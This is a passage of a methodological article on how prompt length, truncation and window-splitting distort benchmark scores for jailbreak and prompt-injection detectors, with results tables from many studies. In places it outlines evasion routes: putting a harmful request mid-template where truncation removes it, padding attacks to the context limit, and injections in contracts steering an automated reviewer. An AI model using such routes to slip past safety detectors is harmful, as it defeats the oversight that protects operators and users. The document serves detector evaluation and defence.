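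The padding added a run of "Note:" tokens to only the honest prompts, so a classifier trained on the padded prompts could separate the classes by detecting that run. Nyoma did not train the residual-rank score, but the repetition may still have affected it. Identical tokens probably produce similar activations, which add few new directions, so repeated filler may raise residual rank less than the same amount of ordinary text. If so, the padding undercorrected for length.

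Using varied filler from a common source in both classes would reduce the problem, as long as the detector doesn't react to the filler itself, which jailbreak detectors sometimes do. Two of the techniques in BELLS-O place a request among harmless questions and answers. Even when the request was also harmless, two dedicated detectors, Lakera Guard and LLM Guard, flagged 41% to 64% of the prompts. Padding benign prompts this way would raise their scores for a reason other than length, so the evaluator should also run the detector on the filler alone.

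### Removing length from activations and scores

With a probe, the evaluator can leave the prompts unchanged and remove length from the activations. For each activation, the evaluator computes the covariance with log prompt length across all prompts. These covariances form a vector, and scaling it to length 1 gives the length direction w. The evaluator then replaces each prompt's activations h with

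h′ = h − (h · w)w

and retrains the probe. The new activations have zero covariance with log length in the data used to compute w, so no linear regression on them can predict it there. If the probe's AUROC falls, length may have contributed to the original score.

A check for prompt length would be useful for probes that study how language models judge sources. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, trained a probe to separate sound descriptions of research methods from ill-suited technical jargon. When they trained it in one professional field and tested it in another, it reached an AUROC of 0.92 in OLMo 3.1 and 0.83 in Qwen 32B. The probe could still be relying on length, because the sound and unsound descriptions use entirely different text. If one kind is longer in every field, a length cue will also transfer between fields.

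Pradhan and Goley also trained a probe on texts that had the same description of methods and differed only in whether the reported statistics were valid or impossible. These texts can hardly differ in length, and the probe's AUROC across fields was only 0.56 and 0.52. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models represent the style of a methods description but not whether its numbers are valid. This is plausible, but the two contrasts differ in how much text changes, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of length.

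If removing the length direction w lowers AUROC, the probe may have used length, or the removal may have discarded real information about attacks. When attacks are longer on average, the covariance between activations and length includes part of the difference between the average attack and average benign activations, so w points partly along a difference that a valid probe needs. Computing w from benign prompts alone avoids this, because they all have the same label.

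An unchanged AUROC is not conclusive either, because linear removal misses non-linear effects of length. Suppose every attack has medium length, while half the benign prompts are short and half are long. Let t be −1 for short prompts, 0 for medium and 1 for long, and suppose the model has one activation equal to t and another equal to t². The covariance between t and t² is zero, so the procedure removes the first activation and leaves the second unchanged. The second activation is 0 for every attack and 1 for every benign prompt, so it separates the classes perfectly by length alone.

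The method also assumes that the length direction is the same in the data used to compute it and in the test data, but directions can change between datasets. When Pradhan and Goley showed the models single claims, a probe for impossible statistics trained on public-health texts had an AUROC of 0.00 on venture-capital texts, meaning it ranked every pair the wrong way round. If the length direction changed that much between two jailbreak datasets, removing the one found in the first would not remove length from the second.

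Partial correlation applies a similar adjustment to the final scores, so it works for any detector that outputs a number. The evaluator regresses the scores on length, regresses the labels on length, and correlates the two sets of residuals. With a single measure of length z, a score x and a label y, the result is

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

In the banded example, length and label correlate at 0.8. If a detector's scores correlate at 0.9 with length and 0.72 with the label, their partial correlation with the label, controlling for length, is zero, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the scores correlated at 0.80 with the label instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.31.

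*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* uses regression to control for length when testing a method that detects harmful fine-tuning from a model's weights, without classifying prompts. The method's score rises with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 across four models. After the researchers regressed both quantities on the average lengths of the training prompts and answers, the residuals still correlated at 0.953 to 0.976. Average length explains little of that relationship, at least in a linear form.

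The relationship between a prompt's length and the chance that it is a jailbreak may be far from linear, in which case the residuals from a straight-line fit still depend on length. Regressing on log length or length bands helps with this, but not with missing data. When nearly all long prompts are jailbreaks, the adjusted result depends heavily on a few long benign prompts. When there are no long benign prompts, it depends on how the regression extrapolates the detector's scores to them. A partial correlation also doesn't give an operator a threshold or a false-positive rate.

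### Putting harmful and harmless requests in the same template

A template pair is two prompts that use the same jailbreak template, one with a harmful request and one with a harmless request. The prompts differ only in the request, so the template's length, format and wording are controlled for. If a detector flags both prompts, it is responding to the template.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) included this comparison in BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O. They collected 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and turned them into more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Of the versions with harmful requests, 3,557 used narrative templates, 548 used transformations such as Base64 or reversed text, and 60 came from PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly refines a jailbreak. They tested five dedicated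 systems and asked six general language models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

LLM Guard caught 79.9% of the harmful requests in jailbreak form but only 0.2% of the plain ones. For Prompt Guard, the rates were 54.5% and 4.9%. (The paper's main table appears to have these two column headings swapped, since its breakdown by type of harm shows the low rates for plain requests.) LLM Guard wrongly flagged 0.0% of plain harmless requests and Prompt Guard 0.6%, so a benchmark with only plain benign prompts would make both look very precise. But Mariaccia and colleagues report that both had many false positives and separated harmful from harmless requests poorly, especially in jailbreak form. They chart the rates for harmless requests in jailbreak form but don't give the figures.

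BELLS-O reports results for newer systems. Waibl and colleagues applied the same 13 jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, producing 6,406 prompts. They combined these results with results from other jailbreak datasets. On harmless requests in jailbreak form, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general language models. The table averages attack results over four datasets and false positive results over the three that contain benign prompts.

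| System | Type | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests in jailbreak form flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Ministral 3B | General model | 74.4% | 29.3% |

Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate, but it also flags 81.9% of the harmless requests in jailbreak form. It flagged 20.3% of 300 plain harmless requests, so the jailbreak form accounts for much of the higher false positive rate.

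Whether these flags are errors depends on what the detector is for. People with harmless requests rarely need a jailbreak, so an operator might be happy to block anything that looks like one. But fiction writers use elaborate role-play set-ups for ordinary purposes, and a detector that reacts only to the set-up will block their prompts. Some templates are also objectionable whatever the request. One in BELLS tells the model to play an evil confidant that tries to do harm, and a harmless question inside it may still produce a harmful answer. Mariaccia and colleagues leave harmless requests in jailbreak form out of their overall score because of this ambiguity.

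Waibl and colleagues label all such prompts benign because they want to measure harmful intent. This favours the general models, because the researchers asked them whether a prompt was harmful, while developers train dedicated detectors to recognise the form of an attack. The 50.4% figure is good evidence that dedicated detectors respond to form, but it does not estimate how often they would wrongly flag ordinary users' prompts.

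Template pairs also can't show which property of the template triggers the detector. A detector that flags long prompts would flag a long template around either request, and so would one that recognises the template's wording. Other BELLS-O results make a pure length rule unlikely for some detectors. PIGuard and two versions of Prompt Guard caught under 7% of the harmful requests placed among harmless questions and answers, although this technique makes a prompt much longer than the bare request. To separate the two explanations for a given detector, an evaluator can add a third version of each prompt, with the harmless request inside ordinary text of the same length as the template.

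The requests need to match in length too, because putting them in the same template doesn't change which ones are longer. The JailbreakBench requests would keep their length-only AUROC of 0.654 even inside a 500-token template. Pooling templates of very different lengths brings this AUROC closer to 0.5, but matching the requests also removes the length difference within each template.

Finally, a set of template pairs needs many different harmless requests. One dataset in BELLS-O was made with BET, a tool that combines jailbreak techniques. It applies up to 843 combinations to ten harmful requests but only one harmless sentence, so its FPR measures how often a detector flags hundreds of versions of that sentence. Prompt Guard 2's average FPR across the three datasets exceeds 25% only because of BET.

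## What happens to the score when prompts are cut at the maximum context length?

Putting a harmful and a harmless request in the same template is a useful test only if the request reaches the detector. Many detectors process at most 512 tokens, so a request that follows a 700-token template may be lost, depending on which part of an over-long prompt the truncation rule removes.

### What each truncation rule removes

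Suppose a jailbreak consists of a 700-token template followed by a 30-token harmful request. If the detector can read at most 512 tokens, the software must cut 218 tokens from the prompt.

| Part removed | What the detector reads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| End | First 512 tokens of the template | Last 188 tokens of the template and the whole request |
| Start | Last 482 tokens of the template and the whole request | First 218 tokens of the template |
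| Middle | First 128 and last 354 tokens of the template, and the whole request | 218 tokens from the middle of the template |

The Hugging Face software that most open detectors run on cuts the end of an overlong prompt by default, and this is the only rule in the table that removes the request. If the request came before the template, cutting the start would remove it instead.

An established rule for truncating long inputs to text classifiers is to keep the first 128 tokens and roughly the last 384. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) compared this rule with keeping only the start or only the end, and it did best on two datasets, IMDb and Sogou. The paper's reasoning is that the key information in an article is usually at the beginning and end. This reasoning does not apply to jailbreaks, because an attacker who knows the rule can put the request in the middle, where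 it will be cut.

For some tasks, which part of a text is kept hardly matters. *DeepLearningBrasil@LT-EDI-2023* (2023), an entry in a competition to detect depression in social media posts, tried five ways of dividing 512 tokens between the start and end of a post. The scores ranged only from 0.606 to 0.618. Signs of depression probably run through a whole post, so most selections of 512 tokens contain some. But a harmful request can be a single sentence, so truncation can remove it entirely.

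*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies how quickly a developer can adapt defences to new jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. One of its defences fine-tunes Llama Guard 2, a classifier that reads up to 8,192 tokens, including its own instructions before and after the prompt. When a prompt was too long, the researchers cut its middle so that these instructions stayed whole. Of the six attacks they tested, this probably most affected many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Those prompts would have lost some examples but kept the final request. The description of the rule does not include how many prompts were shortened or how this affected the results.

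### How much released detectors read

Liu compares fifteen prompt-injection detectors and gives the settings for each. Other researchers have also tested some of them on jailbreaks. The table groups the detectors by the year and maximum context length that Liu lists.

| Detector | Year | Maximum context length (tokens) | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1, JasperLS | 2023 | 512 | Truncated |
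| ProtectAI v2, ProtectAI v2-small, TestSavant-L | 2024 | 512 | Truncated |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 2024 | 512 | Split into windows |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 512 | Truncated |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M and 86M) | 2025 | 512 | Split into windows |
| Qualifire Sentinel, Sentinel v2 | 2025 | 2,048 | Truncated |
| Prismor | 2026 | 512 | Truncated |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 1,024 | Split into windows |
| Wolf Defender, Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 2,048 | Truncated |

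Ten of the fifteen detectors have a 512-token limit. The detectors with higher limits all date from 2025 or 2026, as do four of the ten with the 512-token limit. Eleven of the fifteen truncate long inputs, and the other four score them window by window.

The length limit can apply to the chat format around a prompt as well as to the prompt itself. Prismor is a generative model that receives the text inside a chat format, and its documented procedure truncates the whole formatted input at 512 tokens. On long inputs, this removes the marker that opens the model's answer. Liu shortened only the text, so the marker remained. Under the documented procedure, Prismor could have scored worse on long inputs even when truncation left the attack intact.

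Detectors that use text embeddings may read even less of a prompt. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes that a popular embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, cuts its input at 256 tokens. Peng and colleagues used this model for one of the defences they compared with Llama Guard 2. If they kept its default limit, that defence read at most 256 tokens of an attack, while Llama Guard 2 read up to about 8,000.

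A 512-token limit has no effect on a benchmark of short prompts. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) observe in *LongPIBench* that most existing prompt-injection benchmarks use contexts of tens to a few hundred tokens. Their own benchmark contains papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. A detector that keeps the first 512 tokens of a 10,000-token paper reads about 5% of it. Injections succeeded against the target models at the beginning, middle and end of documents, so an attacker has little reason to keep them within the part the detector reads.

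Jailbreaks are shorter, but many still exceed the limit. A detector that reads 512 tokens would miss about 45% of an average-length "Developer Mode" prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection.

### Credit for a request that the detector never read

Truncation can make a detector appear to recognise harmful requests when it received only the template. Suppose a test set has 100 jailbreaks, each with a long template followed by a different harmful request, and the software cuts the request off the end. If the detector flags 95 of them, a results table might list a 95% detection rate for requests about weapons, fraud and other harms, although the detector received none of these requests.

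Replacing every harmful request with a harmless one would not change the detector's input. The detector would flag 95 of the 100 again, and its AUROC for telling the two sets apart would be exactly 0.5. The original 95% still fairly measures how well the detector recognises these templates.

An evaluator who sees 95% of the harmless versions flagged could also wrongly conclude that the detector ignores what a prompt asks for. Here the detector never received the request, because truncation had removed it. Before interpreting results from template pairs, the evaluator should check that the request is still there after truncation.

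### Truncated prompts all have the same length

After truncation, every over-long prompt has exactly as many tokens as the detector can read. If one class has more over-long prompts, an input of that length becomes a sign of that class.

Suppose 80 of 100 attacks exceed 512 tokens, but only 5 of 100 benign prompts do. A rule that flags every input of exactly 512 tokens after truncation has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, is (1 + 0.80 − 0.05)/2 = 0.875. A detector trained on such data could learn this rule from the position of the last token, or from texts that break off mid-sentence.

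A detector might also learn the opposite, that an input that fills the context limit is harmless, if it is trained on truncated versions of long benign documents like those in *PIShield*'s tests. An attacker could exploit this by padding a short attack until it reaches the limit.

Truncation removes some length information. With a 512-token limit, prompts of 600 and 6,000 tokens are both cut to 512, so the detector can't use the difference in their original lengths. If every prompt in both classes exceeds the limit, length no longer separates the classes. A length-only baseline computed from the full prompts may therefore overstate what the detector could gain from length, so evaluators should compute it from the truncated prompts.

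An evaluator can test whether a particular detector uses this cue by extending short benign prompts with ordinary text, some to just below the limit and some to just above it. Since the total length hardly changes, a jump in the scores at the limit would suggest that the detector reacts to truncation.

### Misses on text that the detector never read

Suppose a detector receives only the first 512 tokens of each web page. Ten pages each contain a prompt injection, but only four of the injections fall within that limit. The detector flags those four pages and misses the other six, so its TPR is 40%. That is the right figure for an operator who will truncate pages the same way, but it understates the detector's ability to recognise injections, since it caught every one it received. More training wouldn't help it catch the other six, but a longer context might.

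In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for truncation in 72 papers on language models and security. It clearly affected 14 papers, partly affected 4 and probably affected 6. Only 10 of these 24 papers discussed it.

They looked more closely at vulnerability detection, in which a model judges whether a function contains a security flaw. Eight of the fifteen papers on this task used at least one model that reads 512 tokens or fewer. The table shows how many of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets exceed various token limits.

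| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12,460 | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |

In one case, CVE-2014-2669, the line that causes the flaw lies outside a 512-token context. The benchmark still labels the function vulnerable, so a model that correctly finds no flaw in the visible part is marked wrong.

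These percentages describe function length, not detection scores. A function can exceed the limit while its flaw stays in the part that isn't cut. Evertz and colleagues also measured only vulnerable functions, so the figures don't show whether truncation affects vulnerable functions more often than safe ones.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that cutting the middle of the text to keep 25% of it deleted at least one relevant fact in 99.2% of samples from BABILong, a long-context question-answering benchmark. When a relevant fact is missing, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model's ability to handle the task.

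A low score may have another cause even when truncation clearly removes essential text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* tested a classifier on hallucination detection, where each input is a source passage followed by a question and an answer to check. The 256-token limit removed the question and answer from over 60% of inputs with 257 to 1,000 tokens, and from all longer ones. But the AUROC stayed between about 0.46 and 0.56 even with a longer-context embedding model or with the text split into chunks. The paper attributes the low scores to embeddings being too coarse to capture whether an answer agrees with a passage.

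Detectors can also miss an attack in a long prompt even when they read the whole prompt. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 classifiers for unsafe content by placing an unsafe passage in increasing amounts of other text. The share of unsafe inputs they caught fell by over 50% on average. When the added text was conversation, the average for six of the classifiers fell from 68.7% at about 250 tokens to 44.0% at 2,000 and 27.3% at 32,000. The paper attributes the decline to dilution, meaning that the unsafe passage makes up less of the input. A low detection rate on long jailbreaks could therefore come from truncation, dilution or both.

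Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, tested auditors that decide whether to block an AI agent's next action because a prompt injection has influenced it. One auditor, AgentDoG, had a limit of 15,360 tokens, and longer inputs had their middle removed. This truncated 228 of 1,320 inputs (17.3%) from the coding agent Claude Code and 756 of 1,792 (42.2%) from another, Codex. AgentDoG's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 0.496 for Claude Code and 0.524 for Codex, where chance is 0.5. Liu and colleagues write that truncation probably contributed to these scores but that their data do not establish it as the cause.

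Their figures rule out truncation as the main reason for AgentDoG's poor result on Claude Code. AgentDoG judged 50.8% of those inputs correctly, or about 671. Even if it was wrong on all 228 truncated inputs, it was right on only 671 of the 1,092 intact ones, or 61%. Allowing every action would have been right 56% of the time on the full set, so AgentDoG did poorly even on inputs it could read whole. For Codex, the truncated share is so large that the same calculation cannot rule out truncation as the main reason.

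### Leaving out prompts that are too long

Some evaluators avoid truncation by dropping every prompt that exceeds the limit, so their score covers only the shorter prompts. Suppose a test set has 100 attacks, of which 60 fit within the limit. The detector catches 54 of those 60 and 12 of the 40 longer ones after truncation. Its TPR is 66% on the full set and 90% if the evaluator drops the long prompts. The 90% is correct for short attacks, but a reader may mistake it for the detector's performance on the whole benchmark.

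Dropping prompts also makes detectors hard to compare. A detector that reads 2,048 tokens would keep many prompts that a 512-token detector drops, so the two would be scored on different sets of prompts. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors in model-written text, shows how uneven such losses can be. It excluded responses that hit an output limit, which removed none of GPT-4o's responses but 803 of 4,179 (19.2%) from one especially wordy model. *LatentMD* says this substantially weakens the comparison between models. Evaluators can compare detectors fairly by reporting results on the prompts that fit every detector's limit, alongside results on the full set.

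Liu and colleagues excluded the auditor TS-Guard from their agent tests because it accepts at most 4,096 tokens, while even the shortest input had about 8,500. TS-Guard's developers had not specified how to truncate such inputs, and the researchers chose not to invent a rule. TS-Guard therefore has no score, but all the auditors they tested received the same inputs.

A benchmark can also exclude long attacks before anyone runs a detector. *GenTel-Safe* used a language model to rewrite its attack templates to between 60 and 100 tokens because detectors have an input limit. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected are several times longer on average, so the benchmark can't measure how well a detector handles jailbreaks of that length.

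### Changing the limit but keeping the prompts

*GenTel-Safe* is also one of the few jailbreak studies to vary the limit. It scored the same prompts with limits of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens, excluding two commercial services that have no such setting. On jailbreaks, some detectors did worse at 256 tokens than at 128. Most improved considerably at 384, and scores changed little at 512. The paper's own detector, GenTel-Shield, did best at every limit. The pattern across limits was stronger for prompt leaking, in which the attacker tries to extract the system prompt. *GenTel-Safe* charts each detector's scores separately but describes the changes only in general terms.

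The paper suggests that 128 tokens cover only part of a template or request, which makes predictions less stable, while 384 tokens cover most of both. It adds that the attack text in prompt leaking does not consistently appear at the beginning or end of the input.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 60–100-token templates. Even with a one-sentence request added, most jailbreaks should fit within 256 tokens, so raising the limit to 384 should leave them unchanged. Either many attacks are longer than expected from the stated template lengths, or part of the improvement comes from the benign prompts, which make up half of the dataset and may be longer because they come from other sources.

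One detector's results show why the benign half matters. In *GenTel-Safe*'s main jailbreak test, Deepset's detector flagged every attack but had an accuracy of only 65.7%, because it also flagged most benign prompts. If its accuracy were higher at another limit, the gain could only come from fewer false alarms. A single accuracy figure can't show whether false alarms fell, but separate TPR and FPR figures at each limit would.

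Changes in individual decisions can also cancel out in the overall score. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to judge answers to questions about Indian financial regulation. An earlier version of the judge had cut reference answers at 300 characters and model answers at 500. Judging the 449 affected items again in full changed 52 verdicts, 33 from correct to incorrect and 19 from incorrect to correct, so the number of answers judged correct fell by only 14. Evaluators of jailbreak detectors should therefore count how many individual decisions change when the length limit changes.

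### What to report about truncation

Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting a model's maximum context length and checking whether typical inputs exceed it. If inputs often do, they recommend measuring how often and assessing the effect. For detector benchmarks, readers also need to know which part of an overlong prompt the software removes, which tokenizer counts the tokens, and whether the detector's own instructions count towards the limit.

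The evaluator should report the share of truncated prompts separately for attacks and benign prompts. In a balanced set, an overall share of 40% could mean that truncation affected 40% of each class, or 80% of the attacks and none of the benign prompts. An input at the maximum length would indicate an attack only in the second case. For attacks, it also helps to report how often the request or injection survived truncation.

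A simple calculation shows how much the truncated prompts affect a detection rate. If r is the share of attacks that the software truncated, then

TPR (all attacks) = TPR (intact attacks) + r × [TPR (truncated attacks) − TPR (intact attacks)].

In the example with 60 short and 40 long attacks, r is 0.4, and the TPR is 90% on the short attacks and 30% on the truncated long ones. The truncated attacks therefore lower the overall TPR by 0.4 × 60 = 24 percentage points, from 90% to 66%. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also multiplies the share truncated by the difference in scores, to check for truncation in model outputs. The same formula works for the FPR with benign prompts.

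The product does not measure how much truncation itself changed the score, because longer attacks may be harder to detect even without truncation. A product of zero doesn't rule out an effect either, because the detector might have caught more of the truncated attacks if it had processed their full text.

Scoring the same prompts at several limits better isolates the effect of truncation. The evaluator should keep all the prompts at every limit and report TPR and FPR at one fixed threshold, since choosing a new threshold for each limit would also change the scores. Detectors with a hard limit of 512 tokens can only be tested at lower limits, such as 256 and 128. For these, the evaluator can also move the request from the end of the template to the beginning, where end truncation won't remove it. If the detector then flags more of the harmful prompts but not more of the harmless ones, it can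 use the request when the request isn't cut off.

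## How does splitting long inputs into windows change the score?

A detector can split a long prompt into windows, score each one separately and keep the highest score, instead of truncating the prompt. An attack then reaches the detector wherever it is in the prompt. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page recommends this for prompts longer than 512 tokens. But each extra window adds a chance of a false alarm, so the detector tends to flag long prompts more often than short ones, whatever they contain.

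### How false alarms add up

Keeping the highest score means that the detector flags an input if at least one of its windows scores above the threshold. Suppose the detector flags each harmless window with probability p, independently of the others. An input of k windows escapes only if all k windows do, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that the detector flags the input is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

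With p = 1% and 20 windows, this is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

Windows from the same document usually resemble each other, and this correlation lowers the chance that the detector flags at least one of them. If all 20 windows always received the same verdict, the chance would stay at 1%. As an intermediate case, suppose that the detector flags each window independently with probability 20% in 5% of documents, and never flags anything in the rest. The average window still has a 1% chance of being flagged, but the detector flags only about 4.9% of 20-window documents, and the share can't exceed 5% however long the documents are. Whatever the correlation, the chance can never exceed k × p, here 20%, so the independent case is close to the worst one.

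*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on its own prompt-injection detector, DeFuse, which looks for injected instructions that lie dormant until some condition is met, such as the user saying "thanks". DeFuse scores 15-word windows that start every five words. The paper tested it at several text lengths, using 500 harmless pieces of email text and 500 containing an attack at each length, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The third column of the table gives the formula's result, with p taken from the false-positive rate on 20-word texts.

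| Words | Windows in a harmless text | FPR if windows were independent | Measured FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 18 | 45% | 30.6% | 0.9999 |
| 500 | 98 | 96% | 85.6% | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 0.9986 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% | 0.9978 |

For inputs of 100 to 1,000 words, the measured rates match what the formula would give if there were only about 60% as many windows, all independent. Some reduction is expected because neighbouring windows share ten of their fifteen words, so they are not independent.

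The AUROC hardly changes because each row compares attacks with harmless texts of about the same length. At 2,000 words, the detector flags every harmless text at the 0.5 threshold but gives nearly all the attacks higher scores.

### Random scores can look like detection

Keeping the highest window score creates a length confound when attacks have more windows than benign prompts, even if the detector has learned nothing about length. A detector that flags 5% of windows at random would flag 5% of benign prompts that fit in one window and 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of attacks that fill ten. A results table would show a TPR of about 40% at an FPR of 5%, which looks like a weak but useful detector.

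The AUROC is even more misleading. Suppose a detector gives every window an independent random score, and each prompt gets the highest score among its windows. When a ten-window attack is compared with a one-window benign prompt, each of the eleven windows is equally likely to have the highest score, and ten of them belong to the attack. The attack therefore scores higher with probability 10/11, so the AUROC is 0.91. If attacks have m windows and benign prompts have n, a random detector's AUROC is m/(m + n).

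With 512-token windows, the effect on typical jailbreaks is smaller. The average jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' collection is slightly longer than one window, so it is split into two. Scoring each window at random would give an AUROC of 2/3 when these jailbreaks are compared with one-window chat messages. If the benign prompts are longer than the jailbreaks, as when short jailbreaks are compared with long documents, the confound lowers the AUROC and can hide the detector's real ability.

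An evaluator can measure this confound with a simulation. For each prompt, the simulation draws one score per window from a common pool of benign-window scores and keeps the highest. The AUROC computed from these maximum scores is what window count alone could produce, though the simulation ignores correlation between the scores of windows from the same prompt. Comparing prompts within length bands also controls for the confound if every prompt in a band has the same number of windows.

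### Thresholds that depend on length

An operator can also correct for the number of windows. Szczepaniak and colleagues solve the formula for the per-window rate that keeps the FPR of a whole document at a target α:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k).

For a 1% false positive rate on documents split into 20 windows, each window can have only a 0.05% chance of a false alarm. The operator needs thousands of benign windows to set that threshold, because 2,000 would produce only one false alarm on average. If the windows are correlated, this threshold is stricter than necessary.

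With the stricter threshold, set above the score of every harmless 2,000-word text, DeFuse still caught 96.8% of attacks of that length. Those attacks came from the same stock of phrases as its training data, so it might miss more attacks that are worded differently.

Without a correction, a threshold set on short documents flags far more of the longer ones. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless Enron emails, which have a median length of 200 words. It flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles (median 979 words) and 83.9% of US government reports (median 6,690 words). They attribute the increase to the number of windows, which surely explains most of it for the reports. But the same threshold flagged 17.7% of web pages with a median of 212 words, more than three times the rate for Enron emails. Either the type of text matters too, or a minority of very long pages raises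 the rate.

### Keeping the highest score or taking the average

A detector that averages its scores over the whole input doesn't accumulate false alarms in this way, but a short attack then has little effect on the result. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harmful but mostly not jailbreaks. They trained the probes below and set their thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on both short and long ones. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and the long attacks were built similarly.

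| How the probe combines scores | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The first two probes look interchangeable on short prompts, but on long prompts the first misses nearly every attack and the second flags most of the harmless ones. A benchmark of short prompts would therefore not reveal either failure.

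The third probe takes the maximum score over hundreds of thousands of overlapping windows, yet its FPR barely rises. If the long prompts were 100 times as long as the short ones and the window scores were independent, the FPR would have risen from 0.7% to about 50%. Taking the maximum therefore doesn't have to raise the FPR much, as long as harmless windows almost never score near the threshold. The probes also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of how they combine scores. A smaller version of the second probe flagged only 7.76% of the long benign prompts.

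### Eleven detectors on legal contracts

Contracts are a hard test for windowed detectors because they are long and full of legitimate instructions. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) ran eleven prompt-injection detectors on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones from CUAD, a collection of contracts filed with the US securities regulator. All three researchers work for Ivo AI, and the private contracts come from a contract-review system in commercial use.

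They split each contract into non-overlapping windows of 512 tokens, or 2,048 tokens for two newer detectors, Horizon Labs and Wolf Defender. A detector flagged a contract if any window scored above 0.5. The median contract had 13 windows in both collections. The FPR columns in the table cover all the contracts, while the other columns compare 60 contracts per collection with edited copies of the same contracts.

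| Detector | FPR, private | FPR, public | Attack vs original, AUROC (private / public) | Harmless insertion vs original, AUROC (private / public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.681 / 0.563 | 0.354 / 0.463 |
| Deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 0.828 / 0.588 | 0.717 / 0.567 |
| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 0.476 / 0.646 | 0.442 / 0.567 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 0.369 / 0.519 | 0.358 / 0.500 |
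| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 0.702 / 0.652 | 0.546 / 0.475 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.898 / 0.888 | 0.833 / 0.729 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 0.700 / 0.795 | 0.533 / 0.546 |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 0.648 / 0.682 | 0.442 / 0.458 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.729 / 0.656 | 0.625 / 0.525 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.504 / 0.506 | 0.500 / 0.479 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.513 / 0.493 | 0.550 / 0.504 |

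The number of windows explains some of these false alarms. If every private contract had 13 independent windows, a false-alarm rate of only 0.7% per window would produce PIGuard's 8.6%. That per-window rate would look excellent in a test on short texts. Heimann and colleagues also warn that the public collection has more very long contracts, which alone could raise its rates. But Prompt Guard 1 and ProtectAI v2 flagged a larger share of the private contracts than of the public ones, so the wording or format must also matter.

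A single window of contract text is enough to trigger Deepset and DistilBERT, so splitting is not their main problem. Heimann and colleagues took passages from the middle of 300 private contracts and scored the opening tokens of each at 24 lengths, starting at two tokens. Both detectors were flagging nearly everything by 16 to 24 tokens, before the end of a typical sentence. TestSavant's flag rate was about the same at every length, and most of the other detectors flagged almost nothing at any length.

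Prompt Guard 1, by contrast, often flagged very short fragments, and its flag rate dropped by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Such a detector could falsely flag a document's last window just because it contains only a few tokens. Heimann and colleagues avoided this by dividing the text evenly between the last two windows whenever the final one would have been less than half full. Evaluators who split prompts should therefore report how they handle leftover tokens.

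### Comparing each contract with its own original

To measure detection, Heimann and colleagues inserted nine attacks into each of the 60 contracts per collection. The attacks are instructions for an automated reviewer to reach a particular conclusion, for example that the contract contains no service-level commitments. The researchers then compared each altered contract with its clean original. An AUROC of 0.5 in this paired comparison means inserting the attack did not tend to raise the score.

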